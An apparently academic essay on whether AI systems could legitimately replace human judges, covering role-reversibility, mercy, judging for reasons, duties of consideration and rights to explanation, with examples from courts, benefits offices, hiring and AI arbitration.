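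### Which places have to be exchangeable?

Four cases show that "could be in the other's place" has several meanings. In English law, for example, only the child's mother can commit infanticide, so a male judge could never face the charge.

| Who judges | Could the same rule apply to the judge? | Could the judge suffer a similar loss? | Could the person judged do the judging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A male judge trying a mother for infanticide | No | Yes | In principle |
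| An adult magistrate judging a boy of 14 | No longer | Yes | Not yet |
| A foreign arbitrator in a contract dispute | Usually not | Yes | Perhaps in another dispute |
| A recruiter who has also been an applicant | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| A sentencing system | No | No | No |

If role-reversibility required the judge to be liable to the same charge, it would disqualify the male judge, the magistrate and probably the arbitrator, which few people would accept. The magistrate was once the same age as the 14-year-old boy and may remember it well, but can no longer be brought before a youth court. If that memory is enough, the magistrate needs to understand the boy's situation but doesn't need to share his risk.

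All four human judges could suffer a similar kind of loss, whether of liberty, money or work. Pasquale defends this broader condition, arguing that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can grasp "on a visceral level" what prison or the loss of benefits means. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, philosophers at Edinburgh, call the imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect a "vulnerability gap". The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap* takes up the term in a research project on moral responsibility.

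Human judges can also be far removed from the people they judge. Most judges have never been in prison, and a judge with a private fortune is unlikely to need disability benefit. By Pasquale's standard, a former claimant would be a better person to hear benefit appeals. That is a sensible suggestion for choosing tribunal members, but it makes the difference between a human judge and a machine seem like an extreme difference of degree.

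It is also unclear why vulnerability matters if the decision would be the same without it. If it helps judges understand people, their decisions should be better, and the assumption of equal accuracy already accounts for that. Perhaps it gives judges a standing they would otherwise lack. Soldiers resent a general who orders an attack from a safe distance, even when the order is sound. But we do not usually think the general wrongs them by staying behind the lines, and most soldiers would prefer a competent general in the rear to a poor one at the front. Their resentment may be a response to something real, but whatever that is does not seem very important.

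### What role-reversibility is for

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracy needs role-reversibility when humans judge, but doubts that it still does when AI systems replace them. On this account, role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. Similarly, a kitchen of sealed machines could drop the rule that cooks must wash their hands and still serve food that is just as clean. Ebrahimi Afrouzi nevertheless rejects AI judges on a different ground in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, because they rely on correlations instead of legal reasons.

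How good the reply is depends on what the ends are. One obvious end is to stop a ruling group from exempting itself. Judges who could face a cruel penalty have a reason not to invent one. A machine has no interests of its own to protect, but the legislators who write its rules and the contractors who build it do, so it would be enough for those people to live under the system they control. If the end is to keep judges attentive, a machine might even do better than a person, since it does not tire over many cases.

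Public awareness of what punishment involves is harder to replace. In a country that holds 1,000 jury trials a year, with 12 jurors in each, up to 12,000 citizens experience deciding someone's fate. If machines decided instead, people could still learn about the decisions from published reports or visits to court, but they would no longer make them themselves. This is a real loss, though mainly to the community. Like the moral sense that judges might lose, it does not by itself give the defendant a claim to a human judge.

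Self-rule is the hardest case for Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because it may not be a further end that judging serves. If a program could predict every election perfectly from people's browsing habits, a country could install the predicted winners and save the cost of voting, but its citizens would no longer be choosing their government. If judging one another is part of governing ourselves in the way that voting is, a substitute can't replace it, even with the same results. The comparison with voting is strong for juries but much weaker for professional judges, because every adult can vote and only a few people ever become judges.

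### Mercy

Four years after their first article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez traced role-reversibility through criminal justice philosophy from Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca, and argued that it also facilitates mercy. Mercy is leniency towards someone who deserves the full penalty, and a judge who can imagine being in the dock may be readier to show it. Their article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), holds that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. Brennan-Marquez was more cautious in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's summary, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued that legal rules cannot fully explain mercy and that it will therefore be "far harder to automate" than justice.

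One can test the stronger claim by imagining a sentencing system that can cut any prison term by up to a third. The simplest version would follow fixed rules, such as reducing the sentence of anyone who is terminally ill. *The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023) calls this "justice mercy" and argues that a program can grant it where the aim is to keep punishment proportionate. Six years in prison is a harsher punishment for a dying man than for a healthy one. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, likewise points out that mercy can be part of the law, as when sentencing guidelines make repentance a ground for leniency. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that an offender is entitled to whatever the rules give him, so a reduction under those rules is still justice rather than mercy.

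*The Compassionate Computer* contrasts this with "pure mercy", which departs from justice and is unpredictable. It argues that a system that learns from examples could incorporate some pure mercy too. Trained on 5,000 past pardons, such a system might spare the same people as a merciful judge. A prisoner it released after four years instead of six would be just as free as if a judge had released him. But he would be released because he resembled people who had received mercy before, whereas the earlier judges may have been moved by the person in front of them. If mercy requires being moved, it may well be impossible to automate, but then the claim depends on whether machines can have feelings, and we learn little from it about what they can do for a prisoner.

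Mercy does not always involve attention to an individual. After a civil war, a parliament might pardon 8,000 deserters without reading their names, and we would naturally call this merciful. A parliament that felt compassion for first offenders could also set its automated sentencing system to give them lighter sentences. The system would feel nothing, but the offenders would still receive the parliament's mercy.

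Even if only a human can be merciful, that alone does not give the defendant a claim to a human judge. Mercy is undeserved, so he has no claim to receive it. At most he has a claim to ask for it, as a prisoner who petitions for a pardon might be entitled to have someone read the petition. A court could satisfy that claim by having a person hear the plea for leniency, even if a machine determined guilt and the standard sentence.

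Some philosophers and legal scholars object to even that much mercy. *Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy's description of it as a vice, and Dan Markel's argument that it undermines "a basic norm of reciprocity and fair dealing". If two men commit the same robbery and only one moves the judge to mercy, the other can reasonably ask why he is serving longer. Reciprocity between judge and offender can therefore make the treatment of offenders less equal.

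An experiment with 31 American federal judges lends some support to this worry. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn asked them to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, and varied the precedent and the description of the defendant. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who had mocked the tribunal. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 100 times. The model largely followed precedent, and the description made no significant difference. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40% of the time.

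These results do not show that judges have mercy and machines lack it. The appeal was about guilt, and the model was instructed to affirm or reverse the conviction, so it had no power to be lenient. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a defendant who lost out because of it could not have known. The two men also differed in nationality, and prejudice may have played a part as well as remorse. In a second experiment with professional judges, which Posner and Saran discuss in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), sympathy had no influence.

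### Reasoning under the same law

Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a different kind of reciprocity, in which judges and citizens use the same law to make their decisions. It does not require the judge to risk punishment. The rule of law requires officials to apply the law they have announced. Tasioulas thinks this matters mainly because it respects people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their desires, weigh reasons and act accordingly. A shopkeeper consults the law to decide how to label her goods, and if someone sues her, the judge consults the same law to decide whether she complied. In court she can argue her case, and the judge's reasons can show that her argument was taken seriously.

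Tasioulas thinks an AI judge would resemble the slave doctor in Plato's *Laws*, who relies on trial and error, prescribes without explanation and hurries to the next patient. Plato contrasts him with the free doctor, who explains the illness, learns from the patient and asks for consent.

The same account includes two other values. Explainability requires the justification given for a decision to be the one that actually produced it, and answerability requires someone to take responsibility for the decision. Tasioulas accepts that people are answerable for designing and adopting an AI system, but only diffusely, to everyone it affects, whereas a human judge is answerable to a particular litigant for a particular decision.

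This version of reciprocity better explains why foreigners have a claim to a human judge. A tourist on trial for theft in a country where she cannot vote or serve on a jury has not imposed its laws on herself, so an argument from self-rule seems to exclude her. Yet it would be strange if her claim to a human judge were weaker than a local defendant's. Tasioulas distinguishes a political level of reciprocity, between members of a community, from a cosmopolitan one, between human beings who try to act on genuine reasons. The tourist and her judge share the cosmopolitan level, as do a foreign arbitrator and the parties to a dispute.

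However, Tasioulas's condition does not require the judge to be vulnerable. An invulnerable judge who reasoned sincerely about the law could satisfy it, but not Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's. Tasioulas excludes AI judges because he thinks they cannot evaluate their own goals or commit themselves to the law. He says the same of the more general systems that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates, which would still pursue whatever goals people gave them. His argument would not apply to a machine with rational autonomy, just as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's would not apply to a machine that could be a defendant.

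Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges may be opaque and make up their reasons afterwards. He replies that human judges could at least live up to these ideals, which gives people something to hope for. That is little comfort to a prisoner whose parole board barely opened his file, although he can reasonably hope for a better board next time. Tasioulas also accepts that gains in consistency and speed may sometimes justify using AI, citing backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Someone who has waited nine years for a hearing may care more about getting a decision than about reasoning with a judge.

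### Citizens and job applicants

A recruiter who has applied for jobs herself can easily imagine being in the warehouse applicant's place. But the applicant probably cannot demand such a judge in the name of democracy. If the recruiter is away, the application might go to the owner, who inherited the company and has never applied for a job. The applicant may resent his luck, but if he reads her application carefully and turns her down, he has not denied her a share in self-government.

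The reason lies in the first premise of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, that courts act in the name of citizens, who are jointly responsible for what the courts do. The company acts for its owners, and its applicants are not judging one another through its managers, so switching to a model does not interrupt any practice of self-rule.

Some private organisations do act for the public. If a ministry hires a contractor to decide benefit claims, the argument applies to the contractor as much as to the ministry. It might also extend to employers who together have unusual power. Suppose eight of the ten warehouse companies in a region use the same model with the same cut-off. A refusal then comes close to shutting the applicant out of her trade, much as a licensing board could. But eight human recruiters who all applied the same standard would have the same effect. Democratic equality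 therefore gives her a better argument for public control of the standard, or for limits on how many employers can share it, than for a human recruiter.

Citizens could still pass a law requiring employers to have a person read every application. Passing it would be an act of self-rule, and the applicant would then have a legal claim. But its supporters would have to explain what she lacked before, and they could not do so by pointing out that the managers were her fellow citizens. They would have to point to something the managers could do with her application that the model could not, such as judging it for reasons.

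## Whether a machine can judge for reasons, and why that matters in court

A landlord asks a court to evict a tenant who has paid his rent late four times, and the lease allows eviction after three late payments. One judge orders the eviction because of the lease. Another orders it because she dislikes the tenant's accent, but cites the lease in her written decision. The orders are identical and legally correct, yet the second judge has wronged the tenant. The natural explanation is that a verdict should rest on the reasons that justify it.

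Some philosophers and legal scholars apply the same standard to machines. If a machine reaches the judge's verdict without acting on the judge's reasons, it has not done what the judge did, even if the two decisions match word for word. This objection would hold even if the machine were as accurate as the judge, but it requires showing that machines do not act on reasons, and that acting on no reasons is wrong in much the way that acting on bad ones is. The second point needs an argument because the tenant's complaint against the second judge is about prejudice, and a machine might have none.

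### From soldiers to judges

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to weapons that select their own targets. The first is that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. This objection weakens if the machine's record is good enough. The second is that even a weapon that never made a mistake would not act for the right reasons.

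To support the second objection, Purves and colleagues imagine two soldiers. One enlists out of racial hatred but kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill. The other is a sociopath who obeys the same laws but cannot appreciate moral reasons at all. The sociopath is more like a machine, since he lacks good reasons without having hateful ones. Many people would be uneasy about sending him into battle. Part of this unease is probably a suspicion that he will break the rules when nobody is watching, but some of it may remain even if we know that he won't. Purves and colleagues think AI is in his position. On one leading account, acting for a reason means believing that something counts in favour of the act, and on another it means finding that consideration salient. They hold that AI can do neither.

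Purves and colleagues regard the objection as pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and apply it to an imaginary landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Such a mine would choose its victims without the right reasons. An ordinary mine escapes the objection because it does not choose anyone. They accept this odd consequence, but still think the new mine would be an improvement in that it would spare civilians. The example suggests that the objection is to handing a choice to a machine, and that a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh this objection even when lives are at stake.

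Both points also apply to civil decisions. A pension office leaves no choice to its computer when it applies a fixed age limit, but it does when it lets a model weigh the evidence of a disability. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) expect people to hand more decisions to machines, including decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens.

The importance of motive is harder to extend beyond war. Theories of just war have long required right intentions, but in civil life we often ignore intentions. A bank clerk who approves a sound loan only to meet her sales target does the customer no wrong. Courts are closer to war in this respect, because they use force against people who have not agreed to it and claim to be justified in doing so.

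### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument against AI judges is about whether a machine acts on reasons. It starts from an example by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict share prices by tracking particles. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes one of these Martians a judge. It uses the positions of particles to predict exactly what ink a human judge's printer would have put on the page. A second creature, the "syntax monster", makes the same prediction from statistical patterns in earlier texts.

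Suppose that either of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only answer that the particles were arranged in a certain way, and the monster can only answer that certain words tend to occur together. Neither answer is even an attempt to justify the order, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that Tom could reasonably laugh and keep his money. The monster could still be a good economist, because a market forecast does not need that kind of justification, but a court order does. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI system that works by finding correlations is just as unable to justify a court order, however advanced it becomes.

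The standard is deliberately low. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "the rule requires it" is at least an attempt at justification. Even a tyrant who decides on a whim meets it. The low standard protects the argument from the charge of idealising human judges, but it also makes the loss seem smaller. Tom would surely rather face a monster that always reaches the right result than the tyrant, although only the tyrant's decisions have the right kind of basis.

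Ebrahimi Afrouzi denies that simple devices are counterexamples. The law, not the breathalyser, orders someone to stop driving, and the device only supplies a fact that the law refers to. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries are harder to explain, because they give no reasons and each juror may have voted for a different one. One could reply that juries only settle facts, which does not require this kind of justification, but then a machine could replace the jury too. A machine might then decide whether a defendant committed a murder while a human judge explained his sentence, although whether he is found guilty probably matters more to him.

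### Caring about the case and seeing the person

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation with representations, such as the entries in a claimant's file. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the entries are about. Suppose a file lists a man as living alone, although his daughter sleeps at his flat four nights a week. A system that only reckons can correctly calculate his benefit from that entry. Someone with judgement would notice that "alone" describes his life badly, and would care about getting it right. Smith doubted that the AI methods of the time would lead to judgement, though he did not rule out that a machine could someday have it.

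The distinction helps explain why machines might go wrong in unusual cases, but it is less clear what the distinction adds if they handle those cases well. A system that asked about the daughter and corrected the file would, whether or not it cared, have served the claimant just as well.

*How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) gives a different account of what human judges contribute. It describes moral perception as seeing other people as having experiences and purposes that call for a response. A parent who sees a child shivering wraps her up without first working out that she is cold. We see others this way all the time, but we also fail to, as people did for decades when they took the movements of autistic people to be meaningless. Following the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, van Grunsven treats seeing others justly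 as a task that never ends.

At its best, modern law helps people get better at this task. It rejected torture by the state, for example, and gave disabled people access to workplaces where others meet them. It also brings judges face to face with the people they judge, which can lead a judge to notice that a general rule fits someone badly. Van Grunsven argues that machines cannot take over this role, partly because moral perception involves being affected by another person, and partly because AI systems depend on what can be quantified.

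Judges' perceptions can also be biased. Van Grunsven reports that employers won 92% of court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. A machine trained on those rulings might repeat them, whereas human judges change their minds and eventually retire. Van Grunsven tentatively suggests using AI as a "debiasing sparring partner" to identify where judges tend to misperceive people.

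This is a good reason to keep human judges involved in developing the law, but their involvement mostly benefits future litigants. The argument also supports hearings more directly than it supports human judges. Many courts decide appeals on paper, and a judge who reads a 60-page file without meeting the appellant has little opportunity for moral perception. At a hearing, the judge can be affected in ways that help or harm the person judged.

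### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American legal scholar Volokh argues that we should evaluate a judge's results and ignore the process that produced them. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. For example, a program and ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, then reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. Volokh considers the program good enough to be a judge if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

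Volokh would judge opinions by their persuasiveness rather than their correctness because experts often disagree about which answer is correct. A reader who is persuaded by an opinion, and not just impressed by its craft, already thinks the result is right. For factual disputes, Volokh would instead use test cases in which the organisers know what happened.

He also describes how such a program might work. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each opinion would be, and issue the result whose opinion scored highest. If the best opinion for evicting the tenant scored 0.7 and the best opinion for letting him stay scored 0.4, the program would rule for eviction. Volokh imagines two machines. Judge Hal applies programmed rules of law, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedents. If Robby's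 opinions persuade the panel more often, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal.

Volokh would condemn a human judge who chose a result because it was likely to please voters. He says we want judges to act on their real views, but a machine has none. Yet his program similarly chooses results because they are likely to persuade. This is more acceptable because the audience is legal experts, who should respond mainly to good legal arguments. The method may therefore be a reliable way to find good results, but the reasons in the opinion are still not the machine's reasons for choosing the result.

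Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that anyone can write a justification for a decision after it is made, even for a decision by the Martian. Many disputes also have no single right result. In those disputes, the court's answer is right partly because it came from a procedure that people can defend, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks deciding by reasons is easier to defend than deciding by correlations.

Close cases show the force of this reply. Suppose the program finds equally persuasive opinions for the landlord and the tenant, picks one at random and publishes only that one. The panel may find it convincing, but the tenant could complain that it hides how he lost. The court could meet this complaint by publishing both opinions and admitting that the case was a tie, and it would then be more candid than many human judges. The tenant might still object to losing his home by chance, but a human judge who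 found both sides equally persuasive would also have to decide somehow.

### Reasons that come afterwards

Volokh adds that human judges often do not know why they reached a decision either. He says they react because of "the real neural nets in our brains" and then offer explanations they hope will persuade. The American judges in the war crimes experiment fit this description, since they never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them.

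One answer is that if human judges also lack genuine reasons, that is a problem for human courts, not an argument for AI ones. Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives this answer but also thinks the comparison between human judges and machines confuses two levels. The neurons in a brain correspond to the circuits in a computer. A program's statistical processing is at a higher level and corresponds to conscious human reasoning, which can include reasons that justify a verdict.

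However, it matters where one draws the levels. In a language model, one could treat the arithmetic as the lower level and the legal reasoning the model writes out before answering as the higher one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would reject this on the grounds that a machine's processes reduce to its electronics, whereas human reasoning does not reduce to neurons. But this reply relies on a substantial claim about the mind, which the argument was supposed to do without.

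### Stating reasons, being moved by them and understanding them

Current language models can read a case file, answer objections and write a reasoned decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this changes nothing, because a system that seems to decide a case is really predicting what people would regard as correct. Developers first train these models to predict text, which makes the comparison with the syntax monster natural, but they usually train them further by rewarding good answers. And how a system learned does not by itself show what it does when it works on a case. Law students also learn by reading and imitating earlier decisions.

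Whether such a model judges for reasons depends on the standard we use. The weakest standard, and all that Volokh requires, is that the model states good reasons, which current models can often do. But the judge who disliked the tenant's accent also stated a good reason, so the tenant must be entitled to more than a good stated reason.

He can also demand that the stated reasons be the judge's actual reasons. If the judge is a machine, a court could test this by rerunning the tenant's file with every payment on time. If the model still ordered eviction, its decision cannot have been based on the late payments. The court could also change only the tenant's name in the original file, which should not affect the decision. Posner and Saran ran this kind of test on GPT-4o, and by this measure the model responded to the legal reasons more consistently than the human judges did. A court could run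 one file 500 times with small changes, but it could not test a human judge this way because the judge would remember the case.

Purves and colleagues would say that responding to the right facts is not enough, because being moved by a reason also requires an attitude towards it. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* likewise describes moral judgments as the point "where thought becomes practical". But the tenant can explain his complaint against the prejudiced judge without mentioning attitudes. She would have evicted him even if he had paid on time, so nothing he could have said about the lease would have helped him. If a model's verdict depends on the lease and the payments, he does not have that complaint against the model.

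The most demanding standard requires the judge to understand the reasons. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, suggests that legal practice requires moral judgment, that moral judgment requires a first-person perspective, and that AI may be incapable of having one. On this view, a machine might become far better than any lawyer at describing the law and predicting how courts will apply it, yet be unable to choose ultimate ends. Davis presents this as only the beginning of an argument. Even legal positivists, who deny that the content of the law ultimately depends on morality, generally accept that judges often need moral judgment to apply it.

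Judges do not always fully understand the reasons they rely on. In a patent case, a judge may accept an expert's account of a chemical reaction that she could not explain herself. We expect her to understand why the reaction matters to the dispute, and this kind of understanding shows in how she handles new arguments. If the tenant proves that the landlord twice refused his rent on the day it was due, a judge should see that those two payments no longer count against him. A court can check whether a model also stops counting them. If understanding instead means having a conscious experience, no such check would settle whether the model understands. But anyone who demands understanding in that sense would have to explain, as Susienka must, why people are entitled to a judge who has that experience.

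The second demand is therefore the easiest to defend. It does limit automation, because a court that has not tested its model in this way cannot know whether the published reasons are a pretext, but some machines may satisfy it and some human judges do not.

### AI in courts and arbitration

Most courts that use AI use it to assist judges. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) cites a survey by Northwestern researchers in which 60% of 112 judges reported using at least one AI tool, and just over 22% used them weekly or daily. The judges said adoption was outpacing training.

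*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares the use of AI in core judicial functions, court management and services to the public in Brazil, China and the United States. In China, a Shenzhen court introduced a language-model system in 2024 that helps judges draft their decisions. But China's Supreme People's Court had said in December 2022 that AI may assist judges and must not decide cases in their place. Under the EU's AI Act, too, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", although van Grunsven doubts that this will keep AI from interfering with how judges judge.

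The president of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal has taken the stricter view that both the decisions and the reasons for them must be entirely the decision-maker's own, and that a member who shared the decision with an AI application would be acting inconsistently with the oath of office. This rules out having a model supply the reasons for a verdict the member reached herself, as well as letting a machine make the final decision.

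Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further. Volokh expected it to be the "test bench" for AI judges, because businesses might prefer a quick and cheap decision to a human one. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that Bridget McCormack, as chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, reviewed complaints that lower courts had failed to consider key evidence. She now heads the American Arbitration Association, which launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued only in writing. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final.

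Consent makes AI arbitration easier to justify than an AI court. If people have a claim to a judge who acts on reasons, they can waive it, as two building firms might do to save six months of fees. It is harder to say that a consumer has waived that claim by accepting 30 pages of terms that mention an AI arbitrator on page 24. Volokh suggests that consumer and business groups could agree on a set of test cases and approve an arbitrator that decides them acceptably. Their approval would help show that the arbitrator was unbiased, but not that the consumer had chosen it.

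### The dignity of judicial office

Handing the reasoning to machines might also harm judges. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, distinguish the intrinsic dignity of every person, which technology cannot reduce, from the dignity of an office, which can rise and fall depending on institutions, on how its holders behave and on whether the public respects them. If a stranger spits near a judge's feet without knowing she is a judge, he insults her as a person but does not affect her dignity as a judge.

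Judges owe much of their standing to interpreting the law and giving reasons. Tamez and Symons fear that AI could turn them into "overseers of machine outputs" who gradually lose the ability to reason for themselves. They point to the American federal sentencing guidelines, which judges still rely on heavily even though the Supreme Court has made them advisory. They accept some use of AI in courts, but want judges to understand the systems, be trained to use them, and still have to justify their decisions.

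These are reasons for courts to be careful, but they do not entitle the tenant to a human judge. He is not entitled to a judge of high social standing, and Tamez and Symons accept that it might be good for some roles to lose dignity. He does have a complaint if the judge signs reasons that a model wrote and that played no part in her decision, because her signature misleads him about why he lost his home. This complaint would no longer apply if the court checked that the model's reasons determined the result and told him that a model had decided the case.

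## Consideration, explanation and being treated as an individual

Even if a court has checked that its model's reasons are genuine, the tenant may have other complaints. The model may not have taken into account something important, such as the month he spent in hospital. The court may have told him too little for him to decide whether to appeal. Or he may feel that the court evicted him because of what other late payers tend to do. People often expect a human judge to do better on each point, but it is not obvious that only a human could.

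### What a decision maker must know and weigh

Many people think it is wrong to base high-stakes decisions on an opaque system, but there is no generally accepted explanation of why. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) traces the problem to duties of consideration, which decision makers owe to the people they decide about. Some of these duties are epistemic and concern what the decision maker finds out and believes, while others are practical and concern what they do with that information.

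*What we owe to decision-subjects* discusses epistemic duties to be accurate, to consider available evidence, and not to use morally inadmissible evidence. The warehouse company could fail its applicant in all three ways. Its model might mix up her records with those of someone with the same name. It might process only her job titles and leave out the two years she ran a night shift. Or it might infer from a gap in her career that she has children, and mark her down because parents take more leave. Many people would object to that inference even if it improved the model's predictions.

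The practical duties apply even when the evidence is sound. Suppose the company correctly estimates that the applicant has a 70 percent chance of doing the job well. Whether that is enough to hire her depends on how bad it is to refuse a good candidate compared with hiring a poor one. If the company sets its cut-off by considering only its own costs, it gives her interests no weight, however accurate the estimate is. The paper also discusses practical duties that go beyond the choice of a decision rule. Such duties seem plausible because a company could adopt a sensible cut-off and still have nobody who would notice when it fits an applicant badly.

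Opacity matters on this account because a company needs to know what its model relies on to tell whether it has met these duties. A good record is not enough to show that it has, since a model could be right in 80 percent of cases while giving no weight to anyone's experience of running night shifts. Grant and colleagues conclude that such breaches are a weighty consideration against opaque systems, which leaves room for other considerations to outweigh them. For example, a hospital might reasonably keep an opaque program that finds many more tumours than its doctors do.

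Grant and colleagues argue that their approach can meet the main challenges to defences of transparency. One challenge is that nobody can agree on what transparency is. To fulfil duties of consideration, the company needs only the information that would reveal a breach, so it can do without a general definition. That information might be a list of the model's inputs in one case and a series of tests in another. Another challenge is that people are opaque too. But the duties also bind human decision makers, so managers who barely glance at an application breach them.

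For the same reason, these duties do not obviously require a human judge. They fall on the company, which might fulfil them by making sure that its model uses the whole application, testing whether it relies on inadmissible grounds, and setting the cut-off with the applicants' interests in mind. Someone could repeat Susienka's objection that the applicant has then been processed rather than considered, but this needs a separate argument that consideration requires a mind that cares.

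### An explanation that people can use

A company could consider an applicant carefully and still not explain its decision to her. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that powerful institutions owe people explanations. One example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city fired teachers based on scores that nobody could explain to them. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

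The argument has five steps:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them that they cannot realistically avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to them.

Informed self-advocacy requires people to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes or unfair treatment afterwards. A benefit claimant who doesn't know that savings count against her cannot argue for a higher savings limit, avoid exceeding the present one, or point out that the office has counted her sister's account as hers.

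Vredenburgh distinguishes intentional explanations, which give a person's motives for acting, from causal and normative ones. The right to explanation is mainly a right to the causal and normative kinds. The claimant would learn from a causal explanation what people in her position generally have to do to qualify, and from a normative one which rule the office applied and why it is appropriate. Neither requires the decision maker to have had motives, so an organisation can give both even if the machine that made the decision has none.

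People often need an explanation as well as evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position have no father who could do this, and would not know whether a red score was unfair unless someone told them why it was supposed to matter.

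The fourth step is difficult because a precise explanation of a complex system may be too hard to follow, while a simple one may be too crude to help. Vredenburgh answers that a description of the general rules is usually enough. For example, an Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in half a year and claims benefits for the other half. The system would assign her $1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

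Vredenburgh adds that people should have free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and could no longer phone a caseworker to ask which document was missing. The experts could sometimes be AI systems, but the case for human experts is stronger where a decision can do serious harm. The right to explanation may therefore entitle someone to human help but not to a human judge.

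General rules are less useful for exposing a wrong that happens only once. An accurate summary of how courts treat late payments would not reveal that a judge had evicted a tenant because of his accent. Vredenburgh relies on statistical patterns to expose such unfairness, but a single eviction is not enough to establish a pattern.

It is also unclear how strongly this argument supports the warehouse applicant's case. Vredenburgh treats a single employer's decision as less serious than a decision about credit, and leaves open how far fairness requires explanations in the labour market. If the applicant can apply to twenty similar companies, she has less interest in understanding one company's cut-off than a benefits claimant has in understanding how the only benefits office in the country decides.

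Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, give a reason for explaining decisions to people that holds even when they can do nothing about them. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and the judge consulted his COMPAS scores when sentencing him. He would plausibly have received the same sentence without them. Rubel and colleagues nevertheless think he was wronged, because the company that made COMPAS kept its workings secret. The secrecy limited his practical agency, since he could not tell whether he had good grounds for appeal. It also limited his cognitive agency, the ability to understand important parts of his own life.

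The appeal to cognitive agency fits the matched pair well because it still applies when the result is fixed. A woman who has lost her career may want to know why, even if she cannot get it back. But a human judge who sentenced Loomis and refused to say why would deny him the same understanding, so the appeal supports a claim to an explanation whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

### Can automated systems be explained?

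The argument so far assumes that organisations can provide useful explanations of automated decisions. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts this. We can explain an event, at least in part, by identifying the factors that made a difference to it, and a good explanation identifies those relevant to the listener's purpose. A rejected borrower may want to know what to change, while a regulator may want to know whether the bank treats everyone fairly. Taylor argues that it is difficult or even impossible to extract such explanations, including those that give reasons, from many automated systems. If so, it may be better to evaluate these systems by their outcomes.

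For some purposes this seems too pessimistic. The company could rerun its model on altered applications, as a court could with the tenant's file, and might learn that the applicant would have passed with one more year of experience. But changing one input at a time could miss two facts that matter only in combination, and a model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs to test. Many different changes might also have reversed the decision, so someone has to choose which to mention. It will help the applicant more to hear about a course she could take than about a postcode she can't afford to leave.

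The doubt is more serious when it concerns reasons. An applicant who learns that another year of experience would have made the difference still does not know why experience should count for so much. The company has to provide that justification. Vredenburgh's proposal partly avoids the problem, because it asks institutions to defend their rules and does not require the model to have reasons. But if no simple rule describes a model reasonably well, the institution has no rule to defend. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to explanation then excludes some opaque systems that distribute harms or entitlements when the stakes are high.

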